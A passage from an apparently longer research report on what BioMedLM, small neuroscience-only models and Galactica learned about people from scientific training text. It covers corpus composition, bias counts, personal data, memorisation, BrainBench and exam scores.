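For the abstracts, EleutherAI joined each title to its abstract and removed copyright notices. That leaves no author lists.

It is less clear what remained of the full articles after processing. Gao and colleagues describe two steps. They used the program pandoc to convert each article from the archive's file format to plain text with simple formatting marks, and they deleted lines that contained only leftover formatting. Neither step targets case descriptions, quotations or questionnaires, so any of these in the body of an article should have remained. Some material from outside the body also remained. The knee extract opens with the publisher's warning that nothing in the journal replaces the advice of a qualified professional.

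Gao and colleagues do not say whether references, acknowledgements and author names stayed in the training text. Biderman and colleagues state that the Pile excludes metadata (information about a document, as opposed to its text), which would normally include the list of authors at the top of an article. Acknowledgements probably stayed, because they are ordinary prose. It is less clear whether references did, because conversion programs often handle a bibliography as separate data and may have dropped it without anyone deciding to remove it. Until someone inspects the training files, we won't know whether BioMedLM's exposure to researchers' names was slight, very large or somewhere in between.

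BioMedLM's vocabulary may also limit how well the model learns names. Bolton and colleagues built its 28,896 tokens from PubMed abstracts alone, so a surname common in reference lists but rare in abstracts would have no token of its own.

### Gender, religion, race and profanity in the Pile

Gao and colleagues looked for bias in the Pile by counting which words share a sentence with "he" and "she", with the names of religious groups, and with phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". "Military" and "criminal" were associated more with "he", and "married" and "happy" with "she". "Radical" often appeared near "Muslim". "Unarmed" was the top word for black people, and the words around mentions of them had the most negative average tone of any racial group.

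These word lists cover the whole Pile, and the PubMed parts make up only 17.5% of it. "Unarmed" and "republican" (another word that leaned towards "he") look like the vocabulary of news and politics, so BioMedLM may not have learned the same associations. "Cervical", one of the words most closely tied to Hispanic people, probably comes from medical papers on cervical cancer. If so, it is an example of how researchers' choice of what to study can link an ethnic group to a disease.

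Gao and colleagues plot profanity, and the tone of the words around each gender and religion, for each of the 22 parts, but they give no numbers for the PubMed parts. They report that most parts contain less profanity than the web pages. Their profanity detector would be unreliable on medical text because, as they mention, it flags the German article "die" as profane regardless of context. Medical papers often use the English verb "die", so the detector may have counted some of those uses as profanity in PubMed.

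### Authors' names and email addresses

Scientific text also contains personal data, mostly about the scientists. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports counts of email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses in several training corpora. S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers, had about 630,000 email addresses, and peS2o, a related corpus for training language models, had 418,000. Manual checks found that nearly all of these were real email addresses.

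The phone number counts are less reliable. The table in *What's In My Big Data?* gives 1.4 million for S2ORC, more than twice the number of email addresses, but the accompanying text describes that corpus as containing mainly email addresses. In the manual check of peS2o, only 31% of the strings identified as phone numbers were correct, which is unsurprising because papers contain many long numbers.

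*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022), a study of scientific jargon based on S2ORC, notes that each article's entry lists its authors. Removing their names would not make the articles anonymous, because anyone can look up an abstract online and find who wrote it.

Neither source counts personal data in the PubMed parts of the Pile. PubMed Central articles usually print an email address for the main author, so BioMedLM's corpus could contain a great many if the addresses survived the conversion. Biderman and colleagues answer "Not applicable" to the question of whether the Pile could identify individuals, which can't be right because the collection includes the emails of named Enron employees. They expect the Pile to contain some data on sensitive matters such as health and religion, but do not know how much.

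### Repeated passes and memorisation

Suppose one case report describes a beekeeper who believed that an impostor had replaced his wife. Psychiatrists have published many reports of this delusion, so even a single pass through the corpus gives a model many chances to learn that it exists. But the beekeeper's report appears only once per pass. Over 8.67 passes, the model trains on the same words eight or nine times, which makes it more likely to be able to reproduce them.

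Repetition therefore helps the model most with rare details, and most personal details are rare. A ninth exposure helps it learn an author's email address or a name in an acknowledgement far more than it helps with the symptoms of depression.

The number of passes is slightly uncertain. The 34.6 billion tokens match the GPT-2 token count for the two PubMed parts, worked out from the sizes and token rates that Gao and colleagues give. Bolton and colleagues trained with their own vocabulary, which keeps more biomedical words whole and probably splits the same text into fewer tokens. If they counted the corpus in GPT-2 tokens, the number of passes was probably somewhat higher than 8.67.

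BioMedLM's developers were unsure beforehand whether so much repetition would help. Models of this size usually train on a similar number of tokens, but from much larger corpora. BioMedLM kept getting better at predicting both its training text and text held back for checking until the end of training. The improvement on held-back text means that the model learned more than exact wording from the later passes, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model can learn general patterns and particular sentences at the same time. The paper's experiments did not include an attempt to extract training text.

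The passages BioMedLM is most likely to have memorized are probably not about individuals. Gao and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from the Pile's web parts but not from the PubMed parts, and removing near-duplicate documents would not remove a sentence that recurs in otherwise different articles. A publisher's standard warning, printed in thousands of articles and repeated more than eight times in training, is much more likely to be recalled word for word than a passage about any patient or author.

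### GPT-Neo, nearly the same model with general text

GPT-Neo 2.7B is a general model from EleutherAI with nearly the same number of weights as BioMedLM and a similar design. Its training text was the whole Pile. That includes the PubMed text BioMedLM learned from, but by weight 28% of the Pile is web pages and 15% is books, many of them novels. There are also film subtitles, emails and discussion threads. Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned both models on three medical tests:

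| Test | Random guessing | GPT-Neo 2.7B | BioMedLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams) | 25% | 37.7% | 50.3% |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe, with an abstract) | 33% | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| BioASQ (yes or no, with a biomedical passage) | 50% | 67.1% | 95.7% |

BioMedLM won all three comfortably. The gap is largest on BioASQ, but that test has only 140 questions, and GPT-Neo's score there may be little better than always giving the more common answer. MedQA is the most informative test of knowledge because it gives the model no passage to read. Licensing exams include some psychiatry and some questions on how to talk to patients, but Bolton and colleagues do not report scores by subject.

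Comparing BioMedLM with GPT-Neo could be very useful for studying what models know about people, because few other pairs come so close to differing only in whether they were trained on general text. A researcher could ask both models the same questions about everyday life. If GPT-Neo did much better, the most likely explanation would be the novels, subtitles and web pages in its training data.

The match is not perfect, because BioMedLM was also trained on the PubMed text many more times. One full pass through the Pile, which includes its PubMed parts twice, is about 395 billion tokens by Gao and colleagues' figures. Bolton and colleagues put the usual training length for models of GPT-Neo's size at 300 to 400 billion tokens. On those figures, GPT-Neo went through the PubMed text about twice at most, while BioMedLM went through it more than eight times. The two models also had different vocabularies.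 In trials with a much smaller version of BioMedLM, replacing GPT-2's vocabulary with a biomedical one raised the MedQA score from 33.05% to 34.98%.

These differences affect some conclusions more than others. If GPT-Neo scored higher than BioMedLM on a test of everyday social understanding, extra PubMed training could hardly be the reason, since BioMedLM had more of it. If BioMedLM scored higher on a test of textbook psychology, the reason could be the additional passes or the absence of general text, and the result would not show which.

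Such a test should use both models before any fine-tuning and avoid exam questions, which were rare in BioMedLM's training data. It could compare the probabilities each model gives to two endings of a sentence. After "The man apologised to the stranger because", a model with ordinary social knowledge should give a higher probability to "he had stepped on her foot" than to "she had stepped on his foot". It could also measure how well each model predicts film dialogue left out of its training. Bolton and colleagues report neither measurement, and their three comparisons don't show which model has learned more about people.

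### Medical exam scores

Bolton and colleagues also tested BioMedLM on MedMCQA, the Indian exam questions. After fine-tuning on the same practice questions as PubMedBERT, it scored 57.3%, compared with PubMedBERT's 47% and 43% with retrieved passages. BioMedLM is about 27 times larger, so its higher score may not come from training on full articles, which that version of PubMedBERT was also trained on. There is no separate score for psychiatry.

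The remaining exam results come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in subjects from mathematics to philosophy. Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned BioMedLM on the training questions from MedMCQA and MedQA and then gave it four MMLU exams. (The figures in the running text of their paper sometimes differ by up to about three points from those in the results tables, which are used here.)

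| MMLU exam | BioMedLM | Galactica 120B, zero-shot | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical knowledge | 59.6% | 59.2% | 86.4% |
| Professional medicine | 63.1% | 59.6% | 93.8% |
| College biology | 60.7% | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Medical genetics | 69.0% | 70.0% | 92.0% |

BioMedLM scored close to Galactica on the three medical exams with one forty-fourth as many weights, though it had the advantage of fine-tuning on nearly 200,000 exam questions. The choice of exams is unfortunate for judging what the model knows about people. Bolton and colleagues could have tested the same fine-tuned model on MMLU's psychology and sociology exams with little extra work, but they chose the biomedical exams that earlier researchers had used.

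### Answers to patients' questions

Without fine-tuning, BioMedLM continues text like a research paper, and its developers say it is not well suited to answering questions. To make it answer patients' questions, they fine-tuned it on more than 53,000 questions and answers from the web. Some came directly from FAQ pages. The developers made thousands more from Wikipedia by turning section headings into questions. For example, "Signs and symptoms" in the article on plantar fasciitis, a painful foot condition, became "What are the signs and symptoms of plantar fasciitis?"

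The five sample answers in the paper are fluent and address the reader directly. Three mention "your healthcare provider", and the one on arthritis refers to treatment "that's right for you". This reassuring style is common on clinic websites but not in research papers, so the model must have learned it from fine-tuning rather than from PubMed. It may have learned some of the medical facts from fine-tuning too.

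Even an adult with no medical training would notice that some answers are odd. The model's answer about how to unclog ears listed medicated drops, surgically inserted tubes and an operation, but didn't mention earwax, swallowing or yawning. Its answer about how to stop diarrhoea included going to the emergency room "if you have a food poisoning outbreak", although an outbreak affects a group of people, not one person. These oddities may come from training mainly on research literature, but they could equally be the ordinary mistakes of a small model. Fine-tuning GPT-Neo on the same answers might have helped distinguish between these explanations, but Bolton and colleagues didn't do so.

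The BioMedLM paper reports factual errors in the model's answers, especially in numbers. The model estimated that about 1 in 10 people in the United States are deficient in vitamin D, while the paper cites a figure of 35%. The paper describes the answers as generally accurate, but they had not yet been formally evaluated.

### Stereotypes in related models

Bolton and colleagues list nine outside studies that had used BioMedLM by early 2024, on subjects including classifying hospital notes, protein interactions, gut microbes, genetics and medical images. None concerns psychiatry, stereotypes, personal data or everyday reasoning. Bolton and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the model does better on biology than on clinical tasks.

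The nearest evidence on stereotypes comes from encoders. *Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet* (2021) compared four medical and scientific encoders with BERT and RoBERTa on StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to ones that contradict the stereotype. Scores run from 0 for high bias to 100 for little or none. The medical encoders generally scored as more biased than BERT and RoBERTa. SciBERT, which was trained on full scientific papers, did better than the other specialist models and scored 55 on race, against 53 for BERT. The study attributes the difference to the training text, which included hospital records for the worse-scoring models.

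That is only weak evidence in favour of BioMedLM, which also learned from papers and not from hospital records. The two-point gap on race is small, and the scoring range matches StereoSet's combined score, which also falls when a model prefers meaningless sentences to sensible ones. If the study used that score, a medical encoder could lose points just for being poor at everyday English.

*Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models* (2022) used questions adapted from psychology surveys and found that encoders generally associated mental illness with women, but associated some forms of stigma, such as being avoided by others, with men. Training on specialist text reduced the stigma in some respects and increased it in others. These results are too mixed to be a good basis for predicting how BioMedLM would do.

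## Small models trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, and their predictions of study results

A group centred on University College London built BrainBench, a test of whether language models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments published after the models' training text ends. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* and tried it on 15 large models. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) gave the test to small models they had trained from scratch on neuroscience papers alone. (The first author of both papers is Xiaoliang Luo, not the Luo of the BioGPT paper.) More than a third of the test concerns behaviour and cognition, so a good score might mean that a model had learned from research papers something about how people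 think.

### Choosing between two abstracts

Each of the 200 test items pairs an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 with a version that neuroscientists altered. The task is to pick the original, and guessing would be right half the time. The neuroscientists left the background and methods alone and changed the findings, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The altered abstract had to be wrong but still coherent, so one reversal could require many edits. In an item shown in the supplement to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, they changed "lower" to "higher" five times, "slower" to "faster" and "worse" to "better".

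Human participants read both versions and chose one. The researchers gave a language model each version separately, after a sentence telling it that it was a neuroscientist, and measured how well it predicted the text. The version it predicted better counted as its answer. This method suits a small model trained on few exam questions, because the model doesn't have to respond to a question.

The measure is called perplexity. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

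$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Training minimizes this sum, where $P$ is again the model's probability for each token. Dividing by $t$ gives the average per token, and the exponential makes that average easier to interpret. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

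Suppose an abstract begins "After a night without sleep, volunteers" and continues "remembered fewer words". If a model gives those three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.04, or about 2.9. In the altered version, "fewer" becomes "more". If the model gives "more" a probability of 0.1 and the other two words the same probabilities, the product is 0.008 and the perplexity is 5. The original version has the lower perplexity, so the model gets the item right.

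The two versions of a real item share most of their words, and the result depends on the altered words and how well the later text fits them. On the item with the five changes from "lower" to "higher", the general model Mistral-7B favoured the original at the first altered word, the false version about halfway through, and the original again by the end.

### The neuroscience corpus and the scores

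Luo and colleagues collected the small models' training text from 100 journals, covering 2002 to 2022. It contains 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles, without figures or tables, and totals 1.3 billion tokens, about a twenty-seventh of BioMedLM's corpus. Most of the journals deal with the brain and its diseases, but the list also includes *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* and *Autism Research*, so the models had plenty of psychology to learn from.

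The models use GPT-2's design at three sizes, with random starting weights and a new vocabulary built from the neuroscience papers. Training went through the corpus five times. The table compares the smallest and largest with other test-takers:

| Test-taker | Weights | Training text | BrainBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small neuroscience model | 124 million | Neuroscience papers | 63% |
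| Large neuroscience model | 774 million | Neuroscience papers | 72% |
| GPT-2 with further training | 124 million | Web pages, then neuroscience papers | 63.5% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | General text | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | General text | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 large models | 6.7 to 180 billion | Mostly general text | 81.4% |
| Human experts | | | 63.4% |

The experts were 171 neuroscientists, from students to professors, with an average of ten years' experience. Their score rose only to 66.2% when the researchers counted just the answers from people whose self-rated expertise on that item was in the top fifth.

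The small neuroscience model got 126 of the 200 items right, or 63%, with a range of about 56% to 70% at two standard errors either way. It was clearly better than guessing, but its near-perfect match with the experts is partly luck. In the journal article, Luo and colleagues describe the performance of a model trained from scratch as "superhuman", which fits the 774-million-weight model but not the small one.

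### What the vocabulary and the web text added

Luo and colleagues also trained the small model from scratch with GPT-2's original vocabulary, which OpenAI built from web text. This version did worse than the one with the neuroscience vocabulary, though the researchers report the difference only in a chart. Both vocabularies have 50,257 tokens, but they share only 47.9% of them. The researchers had GPT-4 label the tokens, and it associated 25.4% of the neuroscience vocabulary with the field, compared with 12.0% of GPT-2's.

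The new vocabulary keeps more names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole. The researchers think this helped the model make better use of a small corpus, and it also fits more text into the 1,024 tokens the model can process at once. A model's score therefore depends on how its developers split the text into tokens as well as on what the text contains, so a poor score from a model with an unsuitable vocabulary would be weak evidence that the papers contain no useful information.

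For comparison, the researchers took the original GPT-2, already trained on web text, and trained it further on the same papers. They call this fine-tuning, but in this report's terms it is continued pretraining. The resulting model got 127 items right, one more than the small model trained from scratch. At first sight, the web text seemed to have added almost nothing, though there was several times as much of it as there was text from the papers.

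But the two models also had different vocabularies, since the web-trained one kept GPT-2's. Among models with GPT-2's vocabulary, the one that started from web-trained weights did better than the one that started from random weights. So the web text probably did help, and a better vocabulary made up for the lack of it. The comparison doesn't show how the web text helped. It may have taught GPT-2 about people, or only improved its English before it was trained on the neuroscience papers.

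### Items about behaviour, and Galactica's results

Of the 200 items, 75 come from the journal's behavioural and cognitive section. The researchers plot scores by section for the experts and the 15 large models, without giving the numbers, but report no such breakdown for the models trained from scratch. Anyone could calculate those scores, because the model weights and test materials are public, but they would be imprecise. At a score of 63% on 75 items, two standard errors are about 11 points either way.

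The 15 large models include three sizes of Galactica. Luo and colleagues report that every large model beat the experts in every section, so even the smallest Galactica, with 6.7 billion weights, beat them on behaviour and cognition. They give no accuracy figures for Galactica. The general text in its corpus may have contributed to its performance.

Galactica's training text ends in July 2022, before the journal published any of the test abstracts. The text included preprints, though, so it may have contained versions of some of the 2023 papers posted online before journal publication. To look for memorised text, the researchers compared each passage's perplexity with how far a standard compression program could shrink it. The model may have memorised a passage if it predicts the passage easily but the program can't compress it much. The researchers found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address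 but not in the BrainBench abstracts.

That result offers limited reassurance, because papers known to be in Galactica's training text didn't show the pattern either. The method would probably have missed a preprint that the model had seen once. It is somewhat more helpful that abstracts from early 2023 were no easier than later ones, since they should have been easier if preprints had helped. The small neuroscience models are the best protected against this problem because their developers left both preprints and BrainBench items out of the corpus.

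### Knowledge of minds or knowledge of papers

A model could beat chance on BrainBench because it has learned how brains and minds work. If it has learned that sleep loss harms memory, it will assign a lower probability to an abstract that reports the opposite. It could also have learned how researchers report results. Abstracts often state what the researchers expected, and published results tend to agree with it. A model that had learned to follow "we tested whether X impairs Y" with "X impaired Y" could do well even if it had learned nothing about X or Y.

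Luo and colleagues tested whether the models used the whole abstract by giving them only the sentences that contained altered results. The models trained from scratch did worse, so their success can't come entirely from clues inside those sentences, such as a general preference for "increases" over "decreases" or awkward wording introduced when the results were altered. But removing the rest of the abstract also removes any statement of what the researchers expected, so the drop doesn't show whether the models relied on that statement or on other information in the abstract.

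The researchers also tested the large models with sentences mixed in from other abstracts in the same area of neuroscience. Scores fell, but less than they did without surrounding text. Some of the benefit of context therefore comes from the general topic rather than the details of the particular experiment.

To prevent easy clues, the rules for making the items required that nothing else in the abstract give away the true result, and that finding it take knowledge of neuroscience. But the background had to stay unchanged, including any hypothesis stated there. Items whose real results went against the researchers' stated expectation would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that had mainly learned how papers are written should do badly on them, possibly worse than chance.

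Another approach, proposed by Luo and colleagues, is to add papers from neighbouring fields such as psychology to the training text and see whether BrainBench scores improve. If scores improved only on the behavioural items, that would suggest the model had learned something about the mind, particularly if the added papers were no better than the old ones as examples of how to write an abstract.

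The models and the experts also found different items difficult. Among the large models, the correlation between one model's ranking of the items by difficulty and another's averaged 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between a model and the experts it averaged 0.15, and Galactica's three versions ranged from 0.12 to 0.17. The expert ranking is unreliable, however, because the 171 experts gave 1,011 usable answers to the 200 items, or about five per item. Luck therefore has a large effect on which items look hard, and that lowers the correlation. The low correlation doesn't by itself show that the models use different knowledge from the experts.

 

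The two explanations also overlap, because researchers base their expectations on earlier findings. A model that has learned what they expect has indirectly learned some of what they know. Both kinds of learning probably contribute to the scores. Even if knowledge of the mind contributes most, that knowledge is psychological, and BrainBench does not test social knowledge.

### Training on reversed text

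Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained the same three sizes of model on the same papers with the text reversed character by character, so that "memory" became "yromem". They built a separate vocabulary from the reversed text and reversed the test items too. The backward models scored slightly higher on BrainBench than the forward ones, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.238$). The largest forward and backward models both beat the human experts.

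The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models on both the test abstracts and papers held back from training. Their difficulty rankings also correlated less with the experts' rankings, averaging 0.05 against 0.13 for the forward models. Luo and colleagues concluded that these models can learn patterns from any sufficiently structured input, and that their success with language is not good evidence that they process it as people do.

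The same group later found faults in this experiment. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, start from a basic rule of probability. For two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a, b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)$$

A text of any length has the same probability whether the calculation starts from its first token or its last. A model that had learned the true probabilities would therefore have the same perplexity in both directions. The 2024 experiment couldn't test this properly because the forward and backward models had different vocabularies and the texts lacked a marker for where they began, so it compared slightly different sequences of tokens.

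For the new experiment, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models from scratch on the neuroscience papers, using three sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and scrambled) and three random starting points for each combination. All the models shared one vocabulary. Forward and backward perplexities on 9,413 held-back passages correlated at 0.995, though the forward models' were consistently a little lower and the gap grew with model size. The models trained on scrambled tokens did much worse. Luo and colleagues describe the forward and backward models' performance on BrainBench as broadly similar, so the main finding of the 2024 experiment still held after the correction.

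The finding is better evidence of how these models learn than of what they learn. No person could learn neuroscience by reading papers backwards, letter by letter, so a model can match experts on this test without learning as they do. But reversed papers still contain both the habits of scientific writing and facts about people, such as the link between sleep loss and poor memory. A model could learn either, and its success on the test doesn't show which it relied on.

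## What Galactica's training text said about people

The small neuroscience models were trained only on papers. Meta AI trained Galactica mostly on papers but added an encyclopedia, textbooks, question-and-answer forums, selected web pages and large sets of exam questions. Taylor and colleagues trained five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion weights, on the same corpus of 106 billion tokens, about three times the size of BioMedLM's. Training ran for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes through the corpus. Every size kept getting better at predicting held-back text for four passes. The team stopped at the start of the fifth, when the largest model began to get worse.

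Papers make up 83.0% of the tokens. Another 6.9% is computer code from research projects, and 2.0% comes from databases of molecules, proteins, planets and the like, which have almost nothing to do with human behaviour. The remaining 8% contains most of the general writing about people.

### Nine subjects left out

Galactica's developers, Taylor and colleagues, left out a good deal of text about people. They used 3 million full articles from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers that also publishes the S2ORC collection. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced that collection as the largest public body of machine-readable academic text. Taylor and colleagues excluded all Semantic Scholar papers in psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology, citing "quality concerns" that they do not explain. They also excluded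 journals with words like "law", "history", "politics", "business" or "religion" in their names, papers not in English, and journals whose papers drew less than about one citation each. Taken literally, the rule on names would exclude the *Journal of Natural History*, which publishes zoology.

*Analyzing the impact of climate change on critical infrastructure* (2023) lists 19 subjects in S2ORC. Galactica excluded nine of them, leaving medicine, biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, computer science, engineering, materials science, geology and environmental science. Only medicine is mainly about people, and it deals with them mostly as patients.

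Judging by later counts, the subject rule probably removed roughly a tenth of the Semantic Scholar articles Galactica would otherwise have had. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) sorts about 6.25 million openly licensed papers from Semantic Scholar by subject, with 364,441 in psychology and 137,257 in sociology. The nine excluded subjects add up to 1.12 million, or 18%, but the true share is lower because one paper can belong to several subjects. According to *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026), 89% of the papers in a recent release of S2ORC are in science, engineering, mathematics or medicine, which leaves 11% for everything else.

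The rule also had gaps. Taylor and colleagues do not say how they treated papers labeled as both medicine and psychology. Lo and colleagues took their subject labels from another database, Microsoft Academic, and did not classify papers they could not find there. The exclusions may not have applied to the 19 million abstracts that Galactica's developers took from Semantic Scholar in addition to the full articles, because their appendix states the rules for "S2", their name for the full-text collection.

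### How the same subjects came back in

Taylor and colleagues report no subject exclusions for any other source. The table lists the main sources of ordinary text by size. The last column is a judgement based on the kind of source, because nobody has published a count of what the corpus contains about people.

| Source | Documents | Tokens | What it probably says about people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
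| arXiv preprints | 2 million | 35 billion | Little; mostly physics, mathematics and computing |
| PubMed Central articles | 3 million | 23 billion | Case histories, interviews, studies in psychology and psychiatry |
| Semantic Scholar articles | 3 million | 18 billion | Mostly patients, after the exclusions |
| PubMed abstracts | 21 million | 5 billion | Average results for groups |
| Wikipedia | 6 million | 5 billion | Lives, customs, history, plots of novels and films |
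| Semantic Scholar abstracts | 19 million | 4 billion | Unclear; perhaps every subject |
| StackExchange | 1.6 million | 1 billion | Questions and replies among researchers, students and hobbyists |
| Filtered web pages | 0.9 million | 1 billion | Unclear; scientific and university sites |
| Textbooks and course materials | 237,000 | 0.5 billion | Possibly introductory psychology and sociology |
| OSF preprints | 55,000 | 0.4 billion | Possibly a good deal of psychology and sociology |

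PubMed Central alone restored much of the psychology that the exclusions had removed. It archives whole psychology journals, including *Frontiers in Psychology*, one of the largest, and it supplied more tokens than the filtered Semantic Scholar articles did. It also contains the case reports and interview studies from which BioMedLM could learn how people explain themselves. The 21 million PubMed abstracts added the group findings that PubMedBERT and BioGPT learned from. No comparable source of papers restored philosophy, history or political science, so the exclusions should have affected those subjects more than psychology.

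OSF, the Open Science Framework, hosts PsyArXiv and SocArXiv, the main preprint servers for psychology and sociology. Taylor and colleagues list OSF on a single line of their table and do not name the servers they drew on. PsyArXiv is probably included, since it is one of the largest servers on the site, but OSF preprints make up only 0.4% of the corpus, so PsyArXiv can't have contributed more than that.

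Wikipedia is the largest source of general knowledge in the corpus, at about 4.7%. The developers describe no filter to keep only scientific articles, and the 6 million documents are close to the whole English edition. Galactica's training text therefore included articles about weddings, elections, football clubs and murder trials. It also included many plot summaries, which state plainly who deceived whom, why, and what happened as a result. Research papers contain almost nothing like that. The developers' claim that Galactica had no general corpus is fair as a statement about proportions, but the Wikipedia text still came to 5 billion tokens, roughly the size of PubMedBERT's entire corpus. Galactica trained on it more than four times.

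The StackExchange text comes from about 40 question-and-answer sites. Most are technical, covering subjects such as robotics, chess and signal processing, but the list includes "cogsci" (cognitive science) and "health". The entry "academic" is probably the site about university life, where people ask how to handle a supervisor who ignores their emails or a colleague who wants undeserved credit for a paper. If so, it is one of the few places in the corpus where people describe their own quarrels and others judge who behaved badly. StackExchange also runs sites on parenting, the workplace and interpersonal skills, but none of these is on the list.

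The developers took the web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web. They trained a program to recognise scientific pages, then manually reviewed the sites it found and kept 200. They also added PDF files from academic sites, such as university sites. Their paper doesn't list the 200 sites, so what the pages say about people is unknown. Still, the selection would have excluded nearly all forums, shops and news sites, and the corpus has no collection of novels, film subtitles or social media.

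The corpus also lacked the full text of many paywalled papers and textbooks, because Taylor and colleagues used only open-access sources. They name this as a limitation. Where they couldn't get the full text of a paper, they used its abstract. For a paywalled social psychology journal, the corpus would have included at most the results, without the questionnaires or what the participants said.

### Exam questions mixed into the corpus

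Galactica's developers mixed the benchmark training questions, in varied wording, into the corpus from the start rather than leaving practice on tasks to later fine-tuning. They call this prompt pretraining, where a prompt is a task written out as text. They argue that a small model may have learned the facts a test requires and still do badly, because little of its corpus looks like a test. Ordinary pretraining gives every token equal weight, so a model gets little practice with a rare format unless developers add more examples of it.

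The corpus contains about 1.3 million of these prompts. (One table in the paper gives a total of 783,599, but its rows add up to 1.31 million.) About 60% concern the properties of chemicals. Another 180,894 are the Indian medical exam questions that Pal and colleagues collected for MedMCQA, some of which cover psychiatry.

Five sets deal more with people and everyday life. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions that adults can answer without looking anything up. RACE comes from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. It contains 27,933 reading passages and 97,687 questions (*EMBRACE*, 2023). Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) built Quoref from Wikipedia paragraphs, and its readers have to work out who or what a word such as "he" refers to. BoolQ pairs yes-or-no questions with Wikipedia passages. Wizard of Wikipedia is a set of conversations in which one person chats about a topic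 with another who can look it up.

| Set | Prompts in Galactica's corpus | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RACE | 29,502 | 12.2 million |
| Quoref | 19,206 | 10.4 million |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 18,246 | 4.5 million |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,644 | 0.7 million |
| BoolQ | 9,333 | 1.2 million |

Together they hold about 29 million tokens, or one token in every 3,700, but they include some kinds of text that the papers lack. Wizard of Wikipedia is probably the largest body of casual conversation in the corpus. The only other dialogue set has 495 prompts.

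CommonsenseQA shows most clearly what a prompt could teach. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), who created it, gave paid workers a concept and three related ones, and asked for questions to which only one of the three was the right answer. One question is what parents encourage children to do when they are bored. The right answer is "read book", and the wrong ones include "sleep" and "travel". A bored child could do any of these, so choosing the right answer depends on knowing what parents approve of. If this question was among the 79% that went into Galactica's corpus, then on each pass, training adjusted the weights to make "read book" more probable after it. The model would have been learning a fact about parents directly from a worker who had deliberately written it down.

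Talmor and colleagues point out that the background knowledge behind their questions rarely appears even on the web, because it is trivial to humans. It should be rarer still in research papers, so a question set like this supplies the social knowledge that a model would have most trouble learning from scientific text.

"Person" and "people" are the two most common concepts in CommonsenseQA, but they account for only about 5% of the questions. When Talmor and colleagues examined 100 questions, 15 depended on a social convention and 41 on where things are found. At that rate, Galactica's corpus held about 1,400 questions on social conventions, though with a sample of 100 the true number could be 50% higher or lower. *SocialIQA* (2019), which introduced a rival test about social situations, describes CommonsenseQA as mostly factual and physical, citing a question about where one would not want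 a fox (the henhouse). *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a large portion of the questions don't concern common sense.

RACE may have taught Galactica more about people because its prompts are longer, averaging about 400 tokens. That is enough for a short story or anecdote with questions about why somebody did something. *RACE* (2017) took these texts from exams for human readers, so a model that predicts the answers well has had practice in following characters and their reasons.

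These sets also taught Galactica the format of multiple-choice tests. A model trained on a quarter of a million such questions learns that the answer will be one of the options, which alone could raise its score on a psychology exam even if it learned no new psychology.

### Two admissions by the developers

Taylor and colleagues say in their limitations section that they did not separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scientific corpus. They add that separating the two would be necessary to find out whether general language abilities are possible from a scientific corpus alone. Their experiments therefore leave open a question very close to the one in this report.

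The developers also say that Galactica absorbs "broad societal knowledge through sources such as Wikipedia". Their example is that the largest version can name Kota Kinabalu as the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, though they advise against using the model for this kind of knowledge. Naming a state capital doesn't require knowing how people act and judge, but a model that learned Malaysian geography from an encyclopedia could have learned about funeral customs from it too. The developers did not test where the knowledge came from, and Kota Kinabalu must also appear in many papers on tropical medicine and ecology.

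The direct test would be to retrain Galactica without Wikipedia, the forums, the web pages and the prompts, and compare the two versions. Taylor and colleagues report no such run. A university could afford to train one of the smaller sizes, but Meta released Galactica's weights without its corpus, so another team would first have to rebuild the text from its sources.

Galactica wasn't built from a model trained on web text, but its own training text included Wikipedia and practice questions as well as papers, so its successes don't by themselves show what papers alone teach. If it predicts that a parent will hand a bored child a book, it may have learned that from the CommonsenseQA question itself. We can learn more from its failures. If the largest version lacks some piece of social knowledge even after four passes through Wikipedia and tens of thousands of practice questions, a model of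 the same size trained only on the papers would very probably lack it too.

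## Galactica's scores on psychology, society and everyday understanding

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica mostly on science, but two of the test collections they used, MMLU and BIG-bench, include tasks about people. MMLU has exams in psychology and the social sciences, and BIG-bench has tasks closer to everyday life, on hints, proverbs and moral judgements. The largest Galactica model answered many of the textbook psychology questions correctly. Its results on everyday understanding were uneven, and some of its successes are weaker than they look.

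### Psychology and social science exams

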